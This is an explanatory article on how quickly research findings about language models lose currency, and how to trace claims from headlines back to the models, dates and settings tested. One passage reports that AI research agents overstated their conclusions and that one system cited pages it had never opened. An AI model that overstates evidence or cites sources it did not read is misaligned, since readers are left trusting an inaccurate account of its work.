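# How long findings about language model behavior stay informative

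## What a finding about a language model covers, and why its reach shrinks

A language model is a computer program that developers train on large amounts of text to predict, piece by piece, how a passage is likely to continue. With further training, it can answer questions, write code and hold a conversation. Products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. Researchers in medicine, law, education and computer science test these models and report how often they give wrong advice, favor one political side or refuse dangerous requests. Journalists, companies and legislators rely on these reports. But each test covers particular model versions on particular dates, and the large developers release new versions several times a year. Later readers therefore have to work out how much of a result still holds, and for which models.

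### One result and its surroundings

In a hypothetical example, a company releases a model called X in January. In March, researchers ask it 200 questions about income tax and mark 60 of its answers wrong, a failure rate of 30%. Their article comes out in November.

They tested a snapshot, which is one fixed build of X whose internal numbers no longer change. A snapshot usually has a date in its name, but most of the company's customers never see that name. They use an app called Helper, which ran on X in March and may well run on another model by November. "Helper" is a floating name, meaning that it stays the same when the company changes the model. ChatGPT is the best-known real example. Elephant in the Lab's *The Invisible Orchestrator* (2025) describes how ChatGPT-5 picks a smaller or larger model for each request and decides whether to look things up online, so two people using the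 same product on the same afternoon may get answers from different models. Answers may also change over time. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) gives the example of a voter who asks ChatGPT about a primary election and may see a different answer from last month's. Researchers have no way to find out later which answers voters saw.

Snapshots disappear too. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) revisits a study that named fifteen models and took its measurements between 30 May and 11 June 2026. By 17 August, ten of the fifteen had gone out of service, and nobody could rerun the study as specified.

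A finding also depends on how the researchers configured the snapshot: what instructions they gave it, whether they switched on a reasoning mode, which tools or web search it could use, how much randomness they allowed in its answers, and how many attempts it got. Even small settings can decide the outcome. In the same paper, the researchers sent one prompt to eleven current models, once with a tight limit on output length and once with a generous one. Eight failed under the tight limit but produced valid output under the generous one. Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer, and this can use up the limit. One prompt is too little to establish a general rate, but the result shows that a setting can make a model seem unable to do something it can do.

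Elicitation is the effort researchers make to get a model's best performance. If the tax researchers sent each question once, with no guidance, they measured roughly what a hurried user gets. Another team might reduce the failures to 12% on the same snapshot by showing X worked examples, letting it reason at length and giving it a calculator. Both figures would be correct for different levels of elicitation, but a reader who sees only "30%" cannot tell which level it reflects.

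### What can go wrong with the 30%

Suppose a newspaper cites the tax result a year later. The result may be wrong, for example because the answer key contains mistakes or a length limit cut X off mid-sentence. It is also imprecise. If the 200 questions are a random sample of all the tax questions that interest the researchers, a failure rate of 30% has a 95% margin of error of about six percentage points either way. That margin accounts for chance in which questions were drawn, but not for a change of model.

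Or the result may be right about X but no longer describe what people use. In February, for example, Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) reported that Oxford University researchers had found that people often got wrong health advice from AI. The finding could still be true of the models tested, but the technology columnist Kevin Roose pointed out that the participants had used only three, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+, and by the time of the article ChatGPT had moved on to GPT-5.2.

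Finally, a finding can be worded more broadly than the test supports. In *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, Iacono (2026) compares the sentence "GPT-4o, queried in September 2024, achieved 68%" with "large language models achieve 68%", which uses a timeless present tense. Both report the same experiment, which may be sound, but the second is a class-level claim, a statement about language models in general that rests on tests of particular ones. Similarly, "AI fails 30% of tax questions" turns a result about one model into a claim about AI in general.

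A general claim about language models can be false on the day it is published, before any new model appears. *Temporal Fact Conflicts in LLMs* (2026) re-examines an earlier claim that language models are generally easier to update on facts that change over time, such as who holds an office, than on facts that do not. In tests on three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model, the claim held for the middle size but not for the smaller or larger one, so it did not hold even within one model family.

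It helps to distinguish these problems because they have different remedies. A wrong result needs a correction. An accurate result about a superseded model needs a date, and anyone who wants to know about current models needs a new test. A sentence that overstates a result only needs rewriting.

### Model age and claim currency

Iacono, of Charles Sturt University, distinguishes two ideas that readers tend to conflate when they go by a study's publication date. Model age is the time between the release of the newest model in a study and the study's publication. For example, a study published in November whose newest model came out in January has a model age of about ten months, which is near the median of 281 days that Iacono found in an audit of 40 publications. Claim currency is how well the evidence still supports a conclusion after the models and the products around them have changed.

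A single study can support several claims, and some stay true much longer than others. "This snapshot of X failed 60 of 200 questions in March" will still be true in ten years. "Helper gets almost a third of tax questions wrong" may have stopped being true before the article appeared. If the researchers also watched people use X and saw them accept confident wrong answers without checking, that observation could hold for a good while, since it is partly about people. The Oxford health study also combines findings about models with findings about people. According to Axios, the bad advice came mostly from the way users asked their questions. A new model does not by itself change how people ask, but it might compensate for a badly asked question, so even this part of the finding could become outdated with the next release.

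Older evidence can therefore be more reliable than newer evidence. Iacono gives the example of a 500-day-old study that may still be authoritative about the system it examined, and a 20-day-old benchmark that may already mislead if its conclusion is about "AI". Corrections also go out of date. Axios's comparison with GPT-5.2 was current for a few months; OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July.

The word "half-life" in Iacono's title is a metaphor, as Iacono says. A literal half-life requires a quantity that loses the same fraction in every equal stretch of time, so that a share of (1/2)^(*t*/*h*) is left after *t* days, where *h* is the half-life. Nobody has measured such a quantity for findings about language models in general. There is also good reason to doubt that a single *h* exists, because the same release may barely change the score on a task that models already do well and make models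 useful for another task for the first time. A reader who discounts every result by a fixed percentage per month has no measurement to base that percentage on.

### Temporal validity

Social scientists faced this problem before language models made it acute. Kevin Munger, a political scientist who studies online behavior, called it "temporal validity" in *Knowledge Decays* (2019). External validity is whether a result from one setting holds in another, such as a neighboring country. Temporal validity is the special case in which the other setting is in the future. Munger argues that this case always arises, because researchers learn from the past and apply what they learn later.

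Munger defines two quantities in terms of *C*(*t*), the set of relevant circumstances that researchers could observe at time *t*. The rate of change, *r*, is the shortest time before the set gains a member that nobody could have predicted from the others. The rate of knowledge decay, *d*, is the time until none of the circumstances in *C*(*t*) still occurs. Both are lengths of time, so a fast-changing object has a short *r*, although Munger also writes of a high *r* when he means rapid change. Studies accumulate faster than they go out of date when *r* is long, as in much of medicine or farming, but they may go out of date first when *r* is short.

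Munger's main example is government censorship. Studies from before the mid-2000s could find that censorship gave a regime favorable media coverage. Then enough people acquired camera phones and internet access, and during the Arab Spring the relationship no longer held. Earlier studies could not have accounted for smartphones because there were none yet. Western experts on the Soviet Union's secretive communications fared even worse after 1989. In both cases the knowledge kept its value for years and then lost much of it in a short time, which is another reason to doubt that findings decay smoothly. Munger notes that researchers can measure a half-life directly when a statistical model repeatedly makes the same kind of prediction from a steady stream of data. They can train the model on one period and measure how its accuracy falls in later ones. Most studies of language models are single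 tests and provide no such stream.

For model X, the equivalent of the smartphone might be web search. If X answered from memory in March and Helper now consults the tax authority's website, the March test provides no information about how well Helper does this. Munger admits that a total loss of information is an extreme case and that people will apply old knowledge to new settings by informally judging how similar the settings are. He sees no way to avoid that informal judgment.

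In *AI as Normal Science*, Munger writes that many studies since ChatGPT's release have reported what it can or cannot do, but that very little of this work is relevant even six months later because "the knowledge decays to zero too quickly". The journal he co-edits, which publishes descriptive research on digital media, now considers tests of language models only if they compare models, places or points in time.

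"To zero" is too strong. In *Gnostic notes on temporal validity*, a reply to a later article by Munger on the same theme, Jang, Offer-Westort and colleagues (2024) argue that knowledge can be useful after it has stopped predicting. An estimate of something that changes fast may be worth having because nobody can make it later, and a series of such estimates shows how the thing changes. They add that the causes of decay can often be studied, especially the way people respond to being measured. They give the example of AI companies, which have a strong incentive to tune their models to well-publicized tests. By that reasoning, publishing the tax study might shorten the time it stays informative, if X's developer reads it and starts working on tax questions.

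### Old failures cited as current ones

Samuel Bowman, then at New York University, gave an early statement of the problem in research on language technology. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2022) criticized scholarly claims that imply the best current systems are much less capable than they are, which he called underclaiming. His main example was the way researchers cited a sound experiment from 2017. Robin Jia and Percy Liang had used a simple program to add material to the passages in a standard reading test for machines. The additions misled the best systems of the day but did not mislead people. One leading system's score fell from 81 to 39 on one version of the altered test and to 50 on another. A system from 2019 scored 89 on the original and 69 and 77 on the altered versions, so the error rate had fallen by about half in two years. Yet researchers kept citing the 2017 result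 as a fact about "current deep learning systems". The newer system still scored 12 to 20 points lower on the altered tests, so the weakness remained, but the citations overstated its size and applied a measurement of older systems to newer ones.

Because analysis takes time, a subtler version of this error is common. Bowman randomly picked ten papers from a 2021 conference, all analyzing existing models. None examined a model newer than summer 2019, and five looked only at BERT, a Google model from 2018. On one test of commonsense reasoning, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while a newer model of similar design reached 96%. Anyone who surveys such a literature will compare the newest systems' successes with older systems' failures, and may conclude that the successes are bogus.

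He also warned about test sets built only from questions a certain model gets wrong. That model scores zero on them by construction, and a similar model will also do badly, however able it is. If the tax researchers had collected their 200 questions this way, the 30% figure would be almost useless for judging how X handles tax.

Bowman thought underclaiming was dangerous for two reasons. A company that sees a system work well every day has little reason to trust researchers who insist that it doesn't work, and will then ignore them when they correctly report that it is biased. And a society that underrates present systems will prepare badly for stronger ones. He proposed that anyone who reports a failure should make clear what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether someone designed the test to make it fail. He deliberately left successes out of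 this rule because, he observed, researchers usually repeat a success on the next generation of models but seldom repeat a failure. People can therefore keep citing an old failure long after a developer has fixed it, because nobody has tested for it again.

The first version of Bowman's *When Combating Hype, Proceed with Caution* (2021) presented underclaiming as a well-meant effort to avoid feeding the hype about AI. In an online discussion of that draft, a reader accepted Bowman's criticism of the individual papers but rejected this explanation of the motive. The reader argued that academics also underclaim in fields without hype, because they gain from making the best existing method look poor, which makes their own look better, and from describing a problem as unsolved just before they solve it. The reader added that academics copy citations from one another without rereading the source.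 Some of Bowman's own examples fit this account better than his, such as a researcher who announces that systems cannot do something and then presents a system that does it. Another commenter pointed to Delphi, a model for moral judgments. Its developers had advertised a score of 91% for Delphi against 52%, about chance, for GPT-3, but GPT-3 reached about 84% with a better prompt and a few examples.

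Bowman largely agreed. He replied that he had included incentives in an earlier draft, and had chosen the kinder explanation partly to keep the goodwill of the people he was criticizing. The published abstract is slightly more careful, saying only that researchers play down successes "often in response to" hype. The incentive explanation is more convincing than the one based on zeal against hype. It also gives readers reason to be suspicious of everyone, not only the skeptics, because incentives also influence people who sell the technology and would like an old favorable result to last.

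An out-of-date finding can also reassure people who ought to worry. X's trouble with income tax is a warning to taxpayers, but failure at a dangerous task is reassuring. If the researchers had found in March that X could not break into a poorly defended computer, a legislator who relied on that finding in November might be far too relaxed. Old successes can mislead in the same way. Suppose X refused 98 of 100 requests for dangerous instructions, and Helper now runs on a successor, a later model from the same family, with web search and new instructions from the company. Iacono counts refusals among the behaviors that such changes can easily shift, and notes that a successor does not necessarily do better than the model it replaces. The refusal result still holds for X in March, but a regulator who wants assurance about Helper in November needs another test.

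## Tracing a claim from headline or policy back to the experiment

Judging whether an old finding needs a new test requires knowing what the old test was, and the version of a finding that reaches a newspaper reader or a parliamentary committee seldom includes that. Suppose a minister tells parliament that AI gets a third of tax questions wrong. Her adviser took the line from a news story based on a university press release, which was based on the article's abstract. The researchers named the snapshot of X, the month, the prompt and the 200 questions only in the methods section, which neither the reporter nor the press officer quoted. Checking the minister's claim means going back through each source to that section. Copying out the exact sentence from each source helps, because the changes are usually small. A model's name becomes "AI", "failed" becomes "fails", or a percentage comes to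 refer to something else.

Most research on these changes concerns health news, and much of it is older than ChatGPT, but it is still a good guide to where to look first.

### Press releases

Scientists tend to blame journalists when news stories overstate studies. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) checked whether journalists were at fault. They collected 462 press releases on health-related research that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the original papers and 668 news stories, and looked for claims that went beyond the papers. Some releases gave readers more direct advice than the paper did. Others presented a correlation as a cause, or drew conclusions about people from work on animals, cells or simulations. The team rated causal claims on a seven-point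 scale, on which "linked to" ranks below "might increase", which ranks below "increases".

| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that had it | News stories that had it when the release did | News stories that had it when the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Stronger causal claim | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about humans from non-human research | 36% | 86% | 10% |

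So most of the exaggeration was already in the universities' press releases. Journalists also added some, in 10% to 18% of the stories that followed releases that did not exaggerate. The data do not prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news, since a scientist who oversells a result to the press office may also oversell it to a reporter. Either way, the press release is the first document to open after the news story when tracing a claim, and universities usually leave their releases online.

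For each of the three kinds of exaggeration, press releases that exaggerated were about seven percentage points more likely to lead to at least one news story, but that difference could easily be chance. Caveats were rare in the releases, but they appeared in the news more often when the release included them, which later led researchers to run experiments on adding them. Sumner and colleagues also note that papers can exaggerate, so a count that treats the paper as correct will miss some of the exaggeration.

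### Small changes of wording

The study of British press releases covered three kinds of exaggeration in one field. In *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*, Wührl, Wright and colleagues (2024) examined wording in more detail and included computer science. They paired 800 findings from papers with sentences about the same findings in science news or on Twitter, and paid people with degrees in the relevant fields to label them. In one pair, the paper described a correlation between fathers talking about weight and adolescents dieting. In the reported version, "parents" talking to "kids" about weight could cause eating disorders. This claim was broader and more causal, but the word "could" also made it less certain.

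The causal relation differed in 54% of the pairs and the level of certainty in 60%. The reported version was more general in 49%. Of the four fields, computer science had the largest shares of findings that gained certainty (43.5%) or became causal claims (18.5%).

These percentages are uncertain because the labelers often disagreed about the same sentence. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only about 0.2 for causality and for generality, and 0.15 for certainty in computer science, compared with 0.88 for the coders of the British press releases. Some of the apparent changes between two sentences must therefore be labeling noise, so 54% and 60% are probably too high. The direction of the changes is easier to trust, because random mistakes would make findings look narrower about as often as broader, whereas 67% of tweets were broader than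 the paper and 17% were narrower. The gap was smaller in science news, where 43% were broader and 29% narrower.

Wright, Pei and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Information Change in Science Communication with Semantically Matched Paraphrases*, had earlier used a less precise method on a larger scale. They trained a program to match sentences in news stories with sentences in the papers behind them, and obtained 1.1 million pairs from 26,784 stories and 12,147 papers. Two other programs estimated how strong and how certain each sentence was. Journalists tended to soften the claims they took from abstracts and to overstate findings that the scientists had discussed under limitations.

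The first half of that result and the British figures can both be true, because an average can fall while a third of cases rise, and the two teams measured different things in different fields. The second half matters more for language models, because the limitations section is where researchers write that they tested a single model, in English, with web search switched off. Wright and colleagues also offer a more innocent explanation, which is that scientists may write differently in different parts of a paper. If they hedge heavily in the limitations section, an ordinary restatement of what they wrote there will look like an overstatement. A reader can settle any particular case by reading that section, which is usually short.

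The same team found that press releases and science and technology outlets stayed closer to the papers than general news did. On Twitter, organizations were more faithful than other accounts, while verified users and people with many followers changed the findings more. A claim from a popular account is therefore worth tracing to its source, even when the account's owner is respected.

### Abstracts and titles

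Sometimes the researchers themselves state a claim too broadly. Linguists call a sentence such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events" a generic, meaning a statement about a whole category with no "some", "most" or "60%" to limit it. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025), in *Generics in science communication*, warn that different audiences interpret such sentences differently. DeJesus, Callanan and colleagues (2019), in *Generic language in scientific communication*, searched the titles, highlights and abstracts of 1,149 psychology articles and found at least one generic about the results in 89% of them. Generics were about as common in articles with small samples as in those with large ones. In follow-up experiments, readers judged a result more important when it was stated as a generic, which gives authors who want attention a reason to use them.

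"Large language models fail at tax questions" is a generic too, and a class-level claim. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audits more than 18,000 papers from 2022 to early 2026 in which researchers tested named language models on practical tasks. The audit is mainly about how far the tested models lag behind the best available ones, but it also estimates that 52.5% of the abstracts make class-level claims (95% interval 47.3% to 57.9%). The odds of such a claim rose by about 23% with each year of publication.

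The estimate comes from a language model that read every abstract. Gringras and Salahshoor coded a sample themselves and used the model's error rate on 231 of those papers to correct the total. The share among the 231 was 53.2%, so the estimate depends little on the correction. One weakness is that a language model, directed by Gringras, also settled the disagreements between the two human coders. "Roughly half" is a safe way to cite the result. It counts papers by their wording, and Gringras and Salahshoor say they do not know which of the broad claims are wrong.

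They also imagine a case in which researchers test GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, with no worked examples, no reasoning mode and no search, and write in the abstract that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A newspaper then reports that "AI fails at clinical diagnosis". The journalist has copied the abstract almost word for word, so a fact-checker who compares the two will find nothing wrong. Tracing a claim about language models only as far as the abstract will therefore often miss where the model's name was dropped. The trace has to continue to the methods section, or to the appendix if the methods section gives only a product name.

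Real headlines also leave out which products were tested and when. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* uses the present tense and names no products. The story reports that the researchers put their questions to five named products in February 2025, but many people will see only the headline, in a search result or a feed.

### Citations of citations

Policy documents add further steps. The footnote under a minister's claim may lead to a consultancy report, which cites a review article, which cites another review. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Steven Greenberg (2009) traced the belief that a protein known from Alzheimer's disease builds up in, and injures, the muscles of people with a certain muscle disease. He mapped 242 medical papers and the 675 citations that connected them on this point. Authors mostly cited studies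 that supported the belief and neglected those that undermined it. Papers with no data of their own multiplied the apparent support. Some authors presented a hypothesis as fact when their only basis was a citation to someone who had proposed it.

A long row of citations can therefore rest on very few experiments. The only way to check is to follow the citations back to papers that report their own measurements, then count the separate experiments. In Samuel Bowman's example of the 2017 reading test, the measurement was sound, but the sentences citing it left out its date. In writing about language models, omitting the date is probably more common than inventing a finding, though nobody has mapped the citations as Greenberg did.

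### Summaries by language models

Students, reporters and officials now often ask a chatbot what a paper found. This adds a step between the paper and the person who repeats its finding, and a reader can add another by asking for a summary of the news story. In a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, 45% of more than 3,000 answers about current affairs from four chatbots had at least one significant problem. Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025) is a small example of how a number's meaning can drift, since the 45% includes faulty sourcing and missing context, and the share with factual inaccuracies was 20%.

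The fullest study of how models summarize science is *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* by Peters and Chin-Yee (2025). They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, four older ones chosen in January 2024 and six newer ones added in March 2025. Of these summaries, 4,300 covered abstracts from science and medical journals and 600 covered full medical articles. The researchers checked whether each summary's conclusion was broader than the original's, not whether it was true. They counted three ways of broadening: dropping a quantity so that the sentence became a generic claim, changing the past tense to the present, and turning a description into a recommendation.

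Some of these changes are slight in their own examples. One paper reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more of one kind of irregular heartbeat, and ChatGPT wrote that it "does not" significantly increase them. Other changes are more serious. A paper on a diabetes trial concluded that two specific weekly doses of a drug worked better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people. LLaMA 3.3 70B, a Meta model, described the drug in its summary as "an effective and safe treatment option", without giving a dose or duration.

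The next table gives results for 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which already contained a broad conclusion. Each figure is the number of additional broad conclusions among the 100 summaries. The researchers used some models through the website and others through an API, the interface for programmers, and tried up to three prompts.

| Model | Access | Plain request | Request to work step by step | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
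|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | API | −1 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | website | 11 | 19 | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | website | 20 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | API | 14 | 17 | 26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | API | 30 | 30 | 36 |
| ChatGPT-4o | website | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | website | 21 | – | – |
| LLaMA 2 70B | API | 31 | – | – |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | API | 69 | 56 | 73 |
| DeepSeek | website | 26 | 48 | 67 |

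ChatGPT-4o, LLaMA 3.3 and DeepSeek stood out, drawing broad conclusions in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and prompt. Asking for accuracy made broad conclusions more common for every model tested that way except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7.

Models may also overrate such sentences. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that language models rated scientific conclusions, including generics, higher than either laypeople or experts did.

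### First trace: the 73%

The findings of the study of machine summaries went through the same chain the study describes, and anyone can still compare the press releases and headlines with the paper.

Joe Wilkins, writing for Futurism in 2025, told readers that up to 73 percent of "seemingly reliable answers from AI chatbots could actually be inaccurate". One step closer to the experiment, Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* gives 73% as the upper limit for how often language models "produce inaccurate conclusions" when they summarize a scientific paper. Peters and Chin-Yee wrote in their abstract that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralized in 26–73% of cases. Their results section shows that 73% is a single cell of the table above, the rate for LLaMA 3.3 when it was accessed through the API, asked to avoid inaccuracies, and tested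 on 100 medical abstracts.

The university kept "up to" but dropped the names of the three models from that sentence, so the top of a range for one model became the top of a range for "these large language models". It also changed "overgeneralizing" to "inaccurate". That word is defensible for a summary, since a person who asks for one wants what the authors wrote. But most readers will take an inaccurate medical conclusion to be a false one, and Peters and Chin-Yee did not check whether the conclusions were false. The irregular heartbeat sentence counts as an overgeneralization even if coffee really has no such effect. At the last step, "summaries" became "answers", which covers responses to anything people ask chatbots.

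The university's headline limits the claim to "most leading chatbots", and its text says that six of the ten models exaggerated systematically. Another release, Scimex's *AI summaries of scientific research oversimplify findings*, is even narrower in one place, where it refers to "some chatbots". Healthcare in Europe printed text from a press release under the headline "Generative AI routinely blows up science findings", which doesn't limit the claim to certain models.

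Even the count of "six of ten" depends on where the threshold for statistical significance is set. ChatGPT-4.5 added 21 broad conclusions and is counted among the six, with a *p* value of 0.047. Claude 3.7 Sonnet added 20 but is not counted, because its *p* value of 0.064 was just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The recommendation to use Claude for such summaries, which appears in both the paper and the university's page, is well supported for the two older Claude models but has little support for the newest one tested.

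A second number from the paper, "nearly five times", changed in a different way. It comes from a comparison using the 600 summaries of full articles, which included no Llama model, but Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* attributes it to ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek and to an analysis of all 4,900 summaries. Experts wrote the human summaries for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest of medical research for doctors. Peters and Chin-Yee point out that a university press office might have done worse.

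The figure is an odds ratio of 4.85, which does not mean five times as many. The odds of something are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and when the thing is common, odds grow much faster than counts. Peters and Chin-Yee report that LLaMA 3.3's summaries were 39 times more likely than the abstracts to contain a broad conclusion, which is also a ratio of odds. In the medical sample, the count rose from 20 in 100 to at most 93, less than five times as many. Peters and Chin-Yee themselves used "times more likely" for the odds, as many medical writers do, so the confusion did not start with the press office or the reporters.

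The third claim to spread was that newer models are worse. Wilkins, as quoted in Birchtree's *Newer LLMs are getting worse at some things*, wrote that the error rate rose "the newer the chatbot was". Live Science went further, saying that models were becoming less "intelligent" with each version. But Peters and Chin-Yee had made an exception for ChatGPT-4.5, the most recent GPT model they tested. In the GPT family, the figures for a plain request rose from 14 to 30 to 45, then fell to 21 with ChatGPT-4.5. The study included no older version of DeepSeek, so it cannot show a trend for that family. Llama and Claude did get worse from version to version, but the older Claude ran through the API and the newer ones through the website, so the configuration changed along with the model. A fair reading is that several newer models were worse than their predecessors in March 2025.

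Some news reports found room for the study's limitations. PsyPost's *AI chatbots often misrepresent scientific studies and newer models may be worse* reported that the researchers tried only a few prompts, concentrated on medicine and used experts for the human comparison. The headline of Times Higher Education's *AI research summaries ‘exaggerate findings’, study warns* (2025) at least attributed the claim to a study.

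### Has anyone tested newer models?

All ten models are now old, and nobody appears to have repeated the 2025 test on current ones with the same texts and coding. The closest study is *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026), which examined seven systems that search for sources and write long reports with citations, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini Deep Research. The study's program extracted each report's main conclusions and searched the cited documents twice, first for supporting evidence and then for anything that limited or contradicted the conclusion. A language model compared each conclusion with the evidence and scored it from 1 to 5, where 3 or more means that the conclusion was materially stronger or broader than the evidence allowed.

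Every system overstated some of its conclusions. On four sets of research questions, about a quarter of Sol's conclusions scored 3 or more for overstatement, compared with about half of Opus 5.5's and 85% to 93% of Gemini's. Severe overstatement, a score of 4 or 5, was rare in Sol's conclusions but occurred in 22% to 35% of Gemini's.

These results cannot be compared with the 73% figure. The newer systems had to find their own sources and weigh conflicting ones, which is harder than shortening an abstract, and a machine judge did the scoring. The results do support a weak version of the old conclusion, that machine summaries of research still tend to overstate findings, but they don't support the old ranking. Claude stayed closest to its source texts in 2025, but in the new study the two Claude systems overstated roughly twice as often as the two from OpenAI. The models may have changed,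 or the new task may favor other strengths. Librarians who still pass on the 2025 advice to use Claude should at least say when it was given.

Some people also make the opposite claim about language models as a class, that their summaries now rival or surpass human ones. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) challenged this claim and tested five recent models on five collections of texts.

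Singha Roy and colleagues reported that GPT-5.6 Luna, a sibling of Sol, opened only 19% of the pages it cited. A citation in a machine-written report is therefore no evidence that the system read the source. Such a report can still save an hour of searching for the right paper, but anyone tracing a claim has to get the model name, the date and the prompt from the paper itself.

### Second trace: the Australian summarizing trial

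In early September 2024, news sites reported that AI had done badly compared with people in an Australian government trial. Cam Wilson of the news site Crikey described it as "worse than humans in every way." Futurism reported that AI summaries of government documents had scored 47%, compared with 81% for human summaries. It concluded more broadly that AI models were a poor replacement for workers, and so unreliable that most organizations might have no practical use for them.

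The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial markets, hired Amazon Web Services to run the trial. According to the report, as quoted by the New Zealand finance site interest.co.nz, the trial ran from 15 January to 16 February 2024 and was meant to assess how well language models could summarize a sample of public submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into audit and consultancy firms. According to the Crikey story, as quoted in Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance*, the team first compared several models and then had the most promising one, Meta's Llama 2 70B, summarize only five submissions. The team prompted it for mentions of ASIC, recommendations and references to more regulation, each with its context and page number.

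Reviewers then scored machine and human summaries without knowing which was which. Riotact (2024) reported that they found wrong information, misplaced context and missing emphasis in some of the machine summaries. The 47% is the model's total score on ASIC's scoring sheet. It does not mean that 47% of the summaries were correct or that 53% of the sentences were wrong.

Few people read the report because of how it became public. The Australian Senate set up its Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence on 26 March 2024, more than a month after the trial had ended, so ASIC had not designed the trial as evidence for that committee. The submissions that the model summarized had gone to a different inquiry. ASIC officials mentioned the trial to the committee in May. Joe Longo, who chaired ASIC, was unhappy with the quality of the model's summaries, and Graham Jefferson, who led the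 agency's digital work, described the trial as "an offline experiment", according to FST Media's *ASIC’s GenAI experiment fails to pass muster*. Two senators, David Shoebridge and David Pocock, pressed for the report. ASIC later supplied it as a written answer, so a trace has to end among the committee's published answers to questions, which a search for news or academic papers may never turn up.

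People who did open it could read ASIC's caveat that the agency expected "future models will improve performance and accuracy of results", which Information Age quoted in *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial*. According to Riotact, Amazon Web Services also stressed that ASIC had not used the trial for any regulatory work. The trade press reported both caveats, which are hard to reconcile with Futurism's sentence about most organizations, although Futurism's story did name the model.

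The trial tested Llama 2, which Meta had released in July 2023, and that detail deserved more attention than it got. By the time of the September 2024 headlines, Meta had released two newer generations, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and the trial had been over for more than six months. "AI is worse than humans at summarizing" was a claim about every model as of September 2024, but it was based on one model from the previous year and five documents.

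ASIC wanted to know whether this tool could save its staff time on this kind of document, and a month of work answered the question. IDM's *ASIC calls a halt to GenAI test* reported that the agency ended the experiment because the summaries were of lower quality than those its staff wrote. That was a reasonable decision about Llama 2, and other agencies considering the same model could have learned from it. Shoebridge, who had obtained the report, kept his conclusions roughly within what it supported. He called it "hardly surprising" that people sometimes did better than AI, and asked that agencies publish such trials routinely, without waiting for a senator to ask.

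## Identifying the system that was tested

After tracing a finding to a paper's methods section, a reader needs to work out exactly what the researchers ran. The details that matter are the model snapshot, access route, test dates, reasoning mode, tools, instructions and number of runs. If the paper omits one of these, the result can still be worth citing, but it can be interpreted in more than one way.

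### What each detail settles

A precise snapshot name, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, identifies one build, in this case the GPT-4o build that OpenAI dated 6 August 2024. "GPT-4o" alone covers several builds. Even a name copied from the API can point to different builds over time. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026) reports that OpenAI changed GPT-5.2 Instant on 10 February 2026, both in ChatGPT and behind the API name "gpt-5.2-chat-latest". Researchers who used that name in January and again in March tested two different models. A later default model, GPT-5.5 Instant, had the API name "chat-latest", according to Neowin's *OpenAI upgrades ChatGPT's default Instant model with better accuracy and personalization*, so a paper that gives only this name omits even the version number.

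The access route is how the researchers reached the model, usually through the company's app or its API. In the app, the company adds its own hidden instructions and may add search, memories of earlier chats and automatic model selection. Through the API, researchers control most of this. A failure found through one route may therefore never occur through the other.

Test dates are often the only way to narrow down which model was tested when a paper gives only a floating name. They matter less if the paper names a dated snapshot, although they still show what a web search could have found.

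If a paper leaves out the reasoning mode, readers can't tell whether a figure like the 30% for X describes quick answers or something closer to the model's best. Leaving out the tools causes a similar problem. A wrong answer is a failure of memory if the model had no web search, but a failure to find or understand a page if it did. A high score with search may also be a poor guide to what the model would get right without it.

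Instructions can change what a score measures. A prompt that allows only "yes" or "no" may prevent a model from working through the problem first, and if the prompt requires a strict format, a correct answer can be marked wrong for not following it.

The number of runs matters because most models' output is partly random. If the tax researchers asked each question once, the overall rate may be accurate, but a reporter who quotes one striking mistake can't know whether X would repeat it. Researchers also score repeated attempts in different ways. Counting a question as solved if any of five attempts succeeds gives a higher score than averaging the five.

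### How often researchers leave them out

Gringras and Salahshoor obtained machine-readable full texts for 4,766 papers, about a quarter of those in their audit, and had a language model look for these details. They also summarize an audit by Ko and colleagues (2025) of 159 medical papers from leading journals, published between November 2022 and June 2024.

| Detail | Gringras and Salahshoor, open-access papers in five fields | Ko and colleagues, leading medical journals |
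|---|---|---|
| Model version | – | 96.9% |
| Test date | 18.4% | 50.9% |
| Reasoning on or off, for models with that mode | 21.2% | – |
| Tools | 5.6%, for models that can use them | 6.3%, web access only |
| Instructions | 71.9%, general prompting method | 49.1%, exact prompt |
| How the study handled randomness | – | 15.1% |

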